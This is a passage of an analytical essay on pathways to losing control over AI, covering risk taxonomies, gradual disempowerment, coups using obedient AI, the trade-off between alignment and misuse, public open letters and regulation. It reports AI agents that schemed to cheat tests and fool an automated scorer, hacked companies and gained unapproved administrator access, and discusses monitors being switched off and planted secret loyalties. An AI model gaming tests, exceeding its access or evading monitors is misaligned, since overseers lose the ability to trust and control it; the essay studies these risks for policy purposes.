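They add that examining the model is enough to assess misalignment "for specific inputs". That qualification matters because a laboratory can be responsible for a problem and still fail to foresee the circumstances in which it will appear. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, grew out of unintended flaws in a test.

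### Google DeepMind's division of the risks

Shah and colleagues sort risks by what would reduce them rather than by how the catastrophe would unfold.

| Area | What goes wrong | What they do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user makes an AI system cause harm, against the developer's intent | Keep dangerous abilities away from bad actors |
| Misalignment | The AI system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | Train better goals, and limit the damage if that fails |
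| Mistakes | The AI system causes harm without knowing that it will | Leave them to ordinary safety engineering |
| Structural risks | Harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it | Leave them to future work |

Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because no adversary is involved. Testing and similar precautions have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and the researchers expect the same methods to work for AI. Structural risks, which include gradual loss of control, are a bigger omission. Each tends to need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution that a company can't create, and people may first have to decide through politics what counts as a solution. Shah and colleagues say alignment research would still help, since governments could then require models to follow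 rules that are hard to define exactly.

These are good reasons for a company to organise its own work this way, but weaker reasons for everyone else to do so, because a risk that a developer can't easily reduce may still be large. Shah and colleagues call the structural risks serious and say that their four areas overlap and don't cover everything.

A coup by the developer fits badly into their categories. They define misuse as something a user does against the developer's wishes. If the head of an AI company used its own obedient model to seize a country, the model would not be misaligned, and the harm would not be structural in their sense, because somebody intended it, though they do include more stable dictatorships among their structural examples. A company's safety team is badly placed to study this danger, and a company is unlikely to state it plainly in its own list of risks.

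Research targets are easier to identify for war between obedient AI systems. Shah and colleagues name military use as one of two settings where a mistake could most plausibly cause severe harm, since rivalry could push armies to deploy AI despite the danger. One of their remedies is to keep AI out of decisions with extreme stakes, and they note that American and Chinese leaders have affirmed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. This remedy would not prevent the version of Critch's story in which human officers retaliate because an AI system has falsely reported an attack. Researchers would also have to study how officers treat such reports when they have minutes to decide.

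### What would remain if alignment succeeded

Even if every model did what its developer and lawful users wanted, coups, wars between obedient systems and most accumulative harms would still be possible. So would gradual disempowerment, if Kulveit and colleagues are right that it is a separate danger. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, they propose four kinds of work to address it. The first is to measure how much influence people still have. For the economy, they suggest recording AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major company decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised. For culture, they would track how much widely consumed material comes from AI and how common close relationships with AI systems are. For politics, one indicator they propose is the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide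 to whether people can still understand the law.

The second kind of work would limit AI's influence, for example through compulsory human oversight of critical decisions or taxes on AI revenue. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more they cost, the greater the incentive to evade them. The third would strengthen people's influence through faster democratic procedures or AI delegates that argue on their behalf. The fourth, which they call "ecosystem alignment", would study how to keep a whole society of people and AI systems serving human values. They admit that nobody yet has a compelling picture of such a society.

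These problems are also hard to study one at a time. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and use the money to support everyone. People would have enough to live on, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. An economist might call the policy a success, while a political scientist might see it as the point when citizens lost their influence over the government.

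*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a similar route, in which AI displaces workers until people can't afford basic necessities. Much of the remedy it describes comes after development, in how society adopts AI and whether people's needs are met, and no lab can do that work alone.

#### Attempts to measure human influence

Some of this measurement has begun. *Tracking AI Influence* is a public website that gathers indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million Claude conversations to measure the narrower effect on individual users. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* calls that research a first step and reports that users tended to rate potentially disempowering conversations well at the time, but poorly when they appeared to have acted on what the assistant told them. Future measures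 should account for this, because a satisfaction survey taken straight after a conversation would miss much of the harm.

The obvious objection is that most of these indicators measure how much people use AI rather than how much influence they have lost. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of a world where everyone uses AI to write all their code. Those people aren't necessarily disempowered, and many would call it a benefit. Several of the measures Kulveit and colleagues propose have the same problem. Legislation can also become more complicated without AI.

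*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a RAND report by Moon and Boudreaux (2026), makes two more relevant suggestions. The first is that organisations and governments should track how many members of "decisive coalitions", roughly the groups able to settle a decision, are human. The second is that they should assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires preserving the necessary expertise and institutions. In the budget case, the second suggestion gives a clear test, which is to switch off the ministry's AI advisers for a month. If the remaining officials couldn't produce a budget, the ministry would have lost control, even if everyone was content. If they could, its heavy use of AI would be much less worrying.

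### Ngo's case for political thinking

Ngo (2025), in *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, argues that people who work on AI safety now influence laws and governments, so they can do harm on a large scale. As a warning, he cites the environmental movement, which he blames for worsening climate change by blocking nuclear power. He expects nearly everyone to become concerned about AI safety as AI grows more powerful, and worries that half of them may be making things worse without anybody knowing which half.

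Ngo wants more people to study the forces that shape politics over decades, with the design of rules for AI in mind. He thinks these rules need checks and balances like those in the United States Constitution, which tries to prevent both anarchy and the concentration of power. In his view, an agency with a simple veto over new AI systems would not be enough. He also wants researchers to work out how governments themselves should use AI, for instance to get a neutral opinion in a political dispute.

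This matters for the narrow argument as well as the broad one. If a plan to prevent takeover let one trusted body control the most powerful AI, anyone who captured that body would gain control of the AI.

One commenter thought Ngo had the history wrong, since oil, gas and coal companies were causing climate change regardless of what environmentalists did. The commenter's more serious objection was that if AI systems begin to improve AI very quickly, political institutions may not be able to keep up, so technical plans shouldn't count on them. That is a reason to have technical plans that would work without political help, but a weak reason to neglect politics, because a fast transition would also mean plotters faced less opposition.

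Another commenter accused Ngo of believing Elon Musk's claim to want decentralised AI. Ngo replied that he should have separated his description of a political platform from his view of what its supporters really wanted. One drawback of bringing politics into research is that it leads to disputes like this, which are much harder to settle than disagreements about how a model behaves. Ngo argues persuasively in his talk that some people should do this work, but an analogy with environmentalism can't show how many are needed.

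### When work on one pathway worsens another

A research programme can succeed at its own task and still leave the world little safer. The clearest case is the conflict between alignment and preventing misuse, which *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines for AI that surpasses people at virtually all mental work. Such a system may disempower humanity if it is misaligned, but if it is aligned with a small group, that group may be able to do the same. Alignment research tries to make AI reliable, and a would-be dictator needs an AI system that reliably carries out a long plan.

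They think the conflict arises from the methods developers actually use, not from the meaning of "alignment". A system that served the interests of everyone who matters morally would leave nobody outside its concern to be harmed. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might have enough of it to prevent a takeover but too little to make a coup practical, or the reverse.

One way to shape a model's behaviour is to have people compare its answers and then train it to give the kind they prefer. Another is to alter the patterns inside the model that correspond to traits such as honesty. Either method can push a model towards harm as easily as away from it. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which introduced a variant of the first method in which the feedback comes from another model, acknowledges that it could make it "easier to train pernicious systems". Developers do train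 models to refuse harmful requests, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a small amount of further training can cheaply remove the refusals. The developers, or whoever controls them, are best placed to do this.

The conflict is sharpest for corrigibility, a system's tendency to let people correct it. An engineer can repair a corrigible system that has a flawed goal, but a dictator can also give that system a new goal. A system that protected its own goals would resist both.

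Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk of an AI takeover is 5% and the risk of people permanently seizing power is 4%. A new alignment technique halves the first risk but makes AI so dependable that the second rises to 6%.

| | Takeover | Human seizure of power | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5% | 4% | 9% |
| With the new technique | 2.5% | 6% | 8.5% |
| With the technique and strict limits on who can direct the strongest models | 2.5% | 4% | 6.5% |
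| With a measure that cuts both risks by a quarter instead | 3.75% | 3% | 6.75% |

The technique lowers the sum of the risks by only half a percentage point, though someone making the narrow argument would say it halved the risk. If the risk of humans seizing power had risen to 6.5%, the technique would have had no net benefit, and any further rise would have made it harmful. The measure in the last row looks half as good to someone counting only AI takeovers, but it lowers the sum by 2.25 points, more than four times as much as the technique alone.

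Adding the figures assumes the two catastrophes can't both happen, though treating them as independent barely changes the result. Adding them also treats the catastrophes as equally bad. Someone who thought a human seizure of power was half as bad as an AI takeover would count the improvement from the technique as 1.5 points instead of 0.5.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue only that some influential techniques plausibly raise the risk of misuse, and they call the matter speculative. Their examples cover a few techniques in a field that changes quickly. The Hugging Face attack also shows that, in 2026, developers still can't make AI systems obey dependably. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't recommend giving up on alignment, which may be worth having even if it always increases misuse.

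Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend looking for work that lowers the risk of either misalignment or misuse without raising the other. Their technical candidates are robustness, meaning that a system behaves consistently even when somebody tries to trick it, and AI control, which limits what a possibly misaligned system can do. Shah and colleagues' second line of defence is a form of AI control, but plotters who ran the company could switch off its monitors. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more hopeful about social measures, such as slowing races between developers, requiring outside assessors to examine a system before release, and making companies liable for harm. These measures seldom seem to lower one risk while raising the other.

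They also suggest two changes to research practice that would take little effort. Safety tests should consider misuse by a system's designers and by people who steal it, as well as by ordinary users. Papers on alignment techniques should briefly assess whether the technique would help somebody misuse AI.

### What breadth and narrowness cost

AI safety is a small field. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite estimates that it accounts for between less than 1% and 2% of publications on AI, but these estimates don't show how much research goes to each pathway to losing control. If the field spreads itself over every pathway, each may end up with a few people and no sustained programme.

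How much research on other ways of losing control would take away from alignment depends on who does it. If a specialist in training language models moves to constitutional law, alignment loses their expertise and law probably benefits modestly. A constitutional lawyer who starts working on AI takes nothing from alignment unless both need the same grant. Much of the research on other ways of losing control needs expertise that alignment research doesn't use, so the two compete more for money and attention than for people.

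A broad programme also has no obvious test of success. A team whose aim is "reducing existential risk from AI" can describe almost any result as progress. This is partly because some of the work, such as preventing coups, never ends. Casper's *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* opens with Plutarch's remark that politics isn't like a voyage, which is over when the ship arrives. But people can still check whether a particular safeguard works, so a programme that names its safeguards is easier to judge than one that names only its purpose.

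A narrow case for existential risk can lead researchers to neglect some dangers. They may work on problems that a laboratory can measure and take responsibility for, then regard the rest as less important because there is less research on them. The danger of an AI company misusing its own systems is especially easy to neglect, since these companies employ many of the people who understand the most capable systems. Nobody in the AI industry is responsible for the problem of automated armies that obey any order either, and the ministry that would be responsible may want such armies.

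### When a pathway deserves its own research agenda

A pathway can be real without needing a separate programme. These five conditions help to decide:

1. The pathway would remain if work on the others succeeded. AI systems that collude to gain power fail this condition, so they belong in alignment research.
2. It needs a different remedy. Shah and colleagues' principle of grouping risks by what reduces them is sound even for people who reject their choice of priorities. If slowing a race between companies would reduce three risks, one group can study the race.
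3. Somebody can name a first result, obtainable within a few years, that would change an estimate or a decision.
4. Somebody could act on the result. If nobody could, the first subject of research should be who ought to have the power to act.
5. The researchers have asked what their success would do to the other pathways, including who else could use their methods.

Coups carried out with obedient AI do well on all five conditions. A useful first study would test whether outside inspectors, told nothing in advance, can find a secret loyalty planted in a model. Courts, parliaments and armies could act on the result. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, a proposed measure of how power is shared among the groups involved in AI, could also give an early sign that power is becoming concentrated, though no index will detect a plot. The fifth condition needs care, since a published method for finding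 planted loyalties may teach people how to hide them.

Wars between obedient AI systems meet the first two conditions, but the people who could run realistic tests work for defence ministries. Outside researchers could start with exercises that measure how often officers question a false warning from an AI system.

Gradual disempowerment justifies a small research agenda now and perhaps a larger one later. Trials of whether institutions can still work without AI are a better start than a general theory of ecosystem alignment, because they are cheap and could show that the institutions can't. According to *Why do we need social singularity?*, the main gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI, but the trials don't depend on that assumption. If progress stalled next year, a ministry would still benefit from knowing whether its officials could write a budget without AI.

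Accumulative risk has the weakest case for its own research programme. Central banks already test how well banks withstand shocks, and security specialists already defend computer networks. Both groups mostly lack a reason to test for several AI-related failures at once, which a joint exercise could supply.

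## Presenting the risk to governments and the public

Research on any of these pathways needs money, access and sometimes new laws, so its supporters have to persuade officials and voters who won't read a six-premise argument. They usually try to do this with a sentence or a short letter. Three such statements have drawn wide attention since 2023, and they differ greatly in what they include.

### Three public statements

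In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence open letter calling for the world to give reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They asked for no particular law or institution.

The sentence is narrow about the outcome but allows any cause. Someone who fears misaligned power-seeking can sign it, and so can someone who expects terrorists to design a virus with obedient AI. But it leaves out a permanent worldwide dictatorship and a comfortable world in which people have lost all influence, although either could be an existential catastrophe.

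In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental work. The prohibition would last until most scientists agreed that developers could build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported going ahead. The preamble lists their concerns: economic obsolescence, disempowerment, losses of freedom, dignity and control, threats to national security, and possibly extinction.

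The institute's announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), lists Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Prince Harry, two evangelical leaders and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories. The signatories didn't all agree about what they had signed. One wrote in Asia Times that it was an unequivocal demand for a global ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Both readings are possible because the prohibition would end once its conditions were met, and the text doesn't specify who would decide when they were.

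Employees of the leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. By launch, 1,134 people had signed it (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). A copy of the list saved that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that 267 of them, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously. The one danger the letter names is that companies may soon automate AI research and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

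| | Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Extinction, from any cause involving AI | Economic, political and military harms, up to extinction | Automated AI research that outruns human understanding or control |
| Signatories | Hundreds of researchers and executives | Scientists, clergy, celebrities and politicians of left and right; later over 50,000 people | Over 1,200 employees of AI companies |
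| Request | Make the risk a global priority | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold | Develop the means to control the pace of AI |

### What followed each statement

Within four months of the 2023 sentence, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated its words about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). Many people polled about the sentence also agreed with it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed, and a 2024 survey in which about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did.

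Agreement didn't lead to much public interest. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the sentence appeared. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. Searches measure curiosity better than support, and von der Leyen's speech shows that a sentence can reach a government without a popular movement behind it. But there is little sign that voters pressed politicians to act, if that is what the signatories hoped for.

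The superintelligence statement had over 50,000 signatories by the time the Center for AI Safety described them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The Future of Life Institute reports that the statement received press coverage worldwide. Evidence that it influenced governments is harder to find. A year later, the US administration was still rejecting calls for sweeping federal legislation, according to the law firm Baker Botts' briefing *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

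"Pacing the Frontier" has had the most visible follow-up. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within about a day. In September Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him the same day. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that by December Amodei was proposing a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that improve AI.

The letter doesn't deserve all the credit, because it appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and Amodei gave it as one of his two main reasons for acting. One reader of a blog post about the letter argued that employees' letters work when they pressure the employees' own managers, and doubted that this one would move a government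 unwilling to cede control to international bodies. Events so far fit that view fairly well, since company heads have responded more than Washington has. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that such letters are very useful, because officials who know they aren't experts can cite them when they act.

### The case for one claim

Each claim in a joint statement gives some people a reason not to sign. If each of five claims puts off a tenth of the people who accept the others, only about 59% will sign the statement. A statement with a single claim avoids this compounding loss and leaves critics only one claim to attack.

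"Pacing the Frontier" went further and kept even its one claim vague. Nate Soares, who puts the danger far higher than most signatories would, complained that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean AI agents that break into other companies, while some signatories meant machines that replace humanity. He compared the letter's opening to engineers praising the commute at the start of a joint statement about a bridge, when they disagree about whether it will collapse. He wanted the letter to say that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

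In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz prefers Soares's sentence but defends the drafters. He thinks that the word "stop" would have lost many signatures, and that people who doubt the worst predictions can still agree that governments should prepare. He cites a count in which about 10% of Anthropic's employees and about 3% of OpenAI's had signed by the first evening. The vague wording drew more support, but readers can't tell from a signature which danger the signer had in mind.

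People usually object that a message about extinction sounds like science fiction. In 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name three likely causes of human extinction, and estimated from their answers that 9% of the public would mention AI and 58% climate change. In an earlier YouGov poll that offered a list of causes, about 17% chose AI. The researchers suggest that some people find the idea plausible only once somebody raises it, or worry about looking silly. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* suggests that comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war may also annoy people who take those dangers seriously, though the data don't show how often this happens. Amodei has also warned that alarmist language brings a backlash.

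Trippenbach and colleagues offer psychological reasons why people dismiss warnings of extinction. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unlike any they have known. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, did influence opinion, but Trippenbach and colleagues reply that its viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and that millions had lived through the bombing of cities. If that is right, extinction messages should become more persuasive as people see AI systems do dangerous things.

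### The case for several

A broad message brings in people whom the narrow one leaves out. Someone who accepts Thorstad's objections and expects AI not to seek power can still fear that a government will use it to watch everybody. A preamble can make it easy for such people to sign if it lists concerns without asking signatories to share them all. The superintelligence statement lists five concerns in support of one demand, so anyone who shares one of them has a reason to sign.

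A broad message also starts from things people already care about. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters taken before the attack on Hugging Face. While 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Since 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, only about 2% thought it likely and named AI, so most of those who named AI probably had some other reason. Persuading more people that AI could kill everyone may not make AI a higher priority for them.

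A broad case may win only narrow regulation, because people tend to demand a remedy for the problem that upset them. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about everyday harms will create political demand for regulation of AI in general. But parents who campaign because chatbots have harmed teenagers will reasonably be satisfied by a law on chatbots and teenagers, which would have done nothing to stop OpenAI's agents. The campaign could succeed without reducing the danger its organisers care most about.

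A broad case also exposes campaigners to the charge of opportunism. Critics can say that they have always been worried about extinction and bring up jobs and children only to win support. Companies face a similar suspicion. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting them use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, according to Baker Botts. The Next Web pointed out that "Pacing the Frontier" came days after the same laboratories had championed openness. A message that lists every harm is easier to suspect, because whoever wrote it can always find a harm that suits the rule they want.

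### Tests of messages

Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to move people to act, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The researchers work for campaign and policy organisations and use the result to support a strategy they favour, so an independent repeat would be useful. They also ran the test before the attack on Hugging Face, when campaigners did not yet have a real incident to describe.

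Focus groups suggest that the evidence given for a warning affects whether people find it plausible. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds that the consultancy Engagious ran in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women, who registered their reactions to a script as they heard it. In the first round, the script supported its warnings about catastrophe by citing Musk, Altman and Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In the second, an account of the attack on Hugging Face replaced the executives. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, many were horrified, and warnings that had seemed like conjecture now seemed plausible.

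The order that worked was present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then the attack, then future catastrophes. Engagious gives no sample size and changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the attack may not explain the whole difference. The new script also included an admission that the danger sounds like Hollywood, and participants responded by mentioning *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

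Legislators have begun to use the same material. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws cite AI agents that schemed to cheat tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. These incidents support the case for misaligned power-seeking. But the Engagious script used one of the attacks to make a longer list of dangers believable. That list included people using AI to gain control over others, and the attack is hardly evidence for that. An honest script would need a separate example for each danger.

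Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a way to switch systems off in a crisis. Conservatives liked specific measures better than "more regulation". The argument over extinction may therefore matter less than it seems to a campaigner promoting a specific measure. However, approval in a focus group shows much weaker support than a vote that depends on the issue.

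### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think warnings about extinction do damage even when they persuade people. *Big bang, low bar* reports that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop discussing a future doomsday while AI was already causing harm, and called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee found the apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it didn't rule out catastrophe.

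Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, put this reasoning into premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment in AI.
2. It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation.
3. It lets companies steer public debate towards the future.
4. It leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet.

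The second premise is that these effects distract people from the harms AI causes today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. AI executives are prominent in policy debates, but so were tobacco and energy executives, whose industries usually played risks down. On the third effect, they find little evidence that companies consistently talk about the future, and note that Google's chief executive called the biased output of its image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. On the fourth, they point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They conclude that the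 argument is "largely unsupported", but concede some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data could be a priority for reducing present harms but useless against a takeover.

The conclusion deserves some caution because Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the superintelligence statement. The vetoed bill is also mixed evidence. It shows that politicians didn't neglect deepfakes, but Bareis and colleagues cite critics who say that such proposals drew the American debate towards speculative threats. Bareis and colleagues describe the bill as making companies responsible for reducing the risk of catastrophe from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

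Events since 2025 have strengthened the case for the second claimed effect. In September 2026 the heads of AI companies led the call to slow down and signed a voluntary White House accord on policing themselves. Baker Botts's description of the accord's controls covers hacking and biological and chemical threats, but doesn't mention bias, privacy or jobs. But the administration already preferred self-policing, so the accord doesn't show that warnings about catastrophe pushed other harms off the agenda.

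The mathematician Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, explains how warnings about extinction could either reduce or increase attention to present harms such as bias. If the total attention available for AI's effects on society is fixed, more for extinction means less for bias. If the warnings make people care more about AI generally, some of that concern may extend to bias. He reports that, according to one study, research on present harms gained attention and resources in the months after the 2023 letters, and that in an experiment, people who had first read about extreme risks became more willing to support work on present ones. Häggström, whose sympathies are with AI safety, considers neither result conclusive.

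The largest test is by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, about catastrophe, present harms or benefits, except for a control group that read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep them consistent.

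In the first and third experiments, the headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of its capacity to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 points in the third, though the latter rise was not significant after correcting for multiple tests. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

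The second experiment gave some evidence of distraction. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference was just short of significance after the same correction. The third experiment, which was larger, found no such fall. There is therefore fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop worrying about bias or lost jobs.

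This finding doesn't settle the question for a legislature. Voters can worry about two things at once, but a committee with ten hearings a year has to choose what to cover, and nobody has run an experiment on committees. The participants answered straight after reading, so the study can't show what years of such coverage would do. It also can't show how people would respond to a message that combined different kinds of headline, since each group saw only one kind.

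### What an auditor can check

A petition can gain from vague wording, but a law has to be specific enough for a company to know whether it is complying and for an inspector to prove when it isn't. If a law required companies to prevent AI from taking away human control, an inspector at OpenAI in June 2026 would have had to argue about what control is. A law could instead require companies to record each time an AI agent gained access to a computer outside an approved list, report it within three days, and let an auditor compare the reports with the system's own logs. The auditor could check that in an afternoon. Under this rule, OpenAI would probably have had to report the agent that gained administrator access to an internal system on 26 June, before the attack on Hugging Face.

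A broad message about "losses of freedom" and "dignity" doesn't specify who must do what. The White House accord is more specific, calling for outside auditors and a board committee to review their reports. But commentators have questioned how strict and clear its controls are, and Baker Botts notes that it has no formal means of enforcement. Auditors can verify that a committee met, but they can't fail a company for poor alignment until someone defines a passing result.

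"Pacing" has the same difficulty. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* says there are countless proposals for slowing AI and that nobody knows exactly what pacing would look like. A government could limit computing power or the use of AI to automate research. It could also make companies hold back finished models for testing, but ChinaTalk doesn't count this as pacing because the companies' abilities would keep growing. A law that only required companies to pace themselves would let them choose the least demanding interpretation.

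Imprecision could also stop companies that are willing to slow down from doing so. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by another law firm, Holland & Knight, American competition law could treat an agreement among rivals to slow development as an agreement to restrict output. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. Legislators who want companies to slow down together may have to specify which agreements are lawful. Amodei's first step, giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, is easier to write into a rule because anyone can check whether the evaluators are on site and what they can open.

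A clause that inspectors can check covers only what it describes. The audit above would miss plotters whose obedient agents never left the approved list. Catching them would take a different rule, perhaps that no official may act alone in giving orders to an army's AI systems. A government that accepts the broad case can therefore act on it only through several specific duties, each with its own inspector and, as California's definitions show, its own threshold of harm.

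### Advice for a legislator, a journalist and a campaigner

A legislator can structure a bill like the superintelligence statement, which gives many reasons in its preamble and makes a single demand in its text. The bill's preamble can be as broad as its supporters like, but for each duty the bill should state who must act, what record they must keep and who may inspect it. Sponsors would do well to ask an auditor and a hostile lawyer to read the draft before any AI expert does. They should also say which ways of losing control the bill leaves out, so that nobody mistakes a law on runaway agents for protection against a coup. Finally, they should find out which companies would gain if smaller rivals couldn't afford to comply.

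The signatures are usually the least informative part of an open letter, so journalists should also report what the signatories asked for, which danger they named, who employs them and how many withheld their names. Poll figures need the same care. When the superintelligence statement appeared, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that 95% of Americans didn't want a race to superintelligence. The institute's own poll, as Hardin reports it, found that 5% supported the current unregulated development and 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe. The remaining 31% may have held some other view or none. Accounts of the attack on Hugging Face should likewise explain that the agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer, which is strange and worrying and doesn't need to be compared to *The Terminator*.

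A campaigner should choose the request first, since that determines how much the audience has to believe. Somebody who wants companies to report incidents only needs to describe an incident. Somebody who wants to prohibit superintelligence has to explain why a prohibition is justified despite its drawbacks, which probably means talking about extinction or permanent disempowerment, even if those messages do poorly in testing. Starting with jobs or children is fair if the campaign also wants something done about them. If it doesn't, supporters will eventually notice, and opponents will probably notice sooner. A campaign with a research budget could give randomly chosen groups the same request with either a narrow or a broad set of reasons, then count how many people in each group had written to their representatives a month later.
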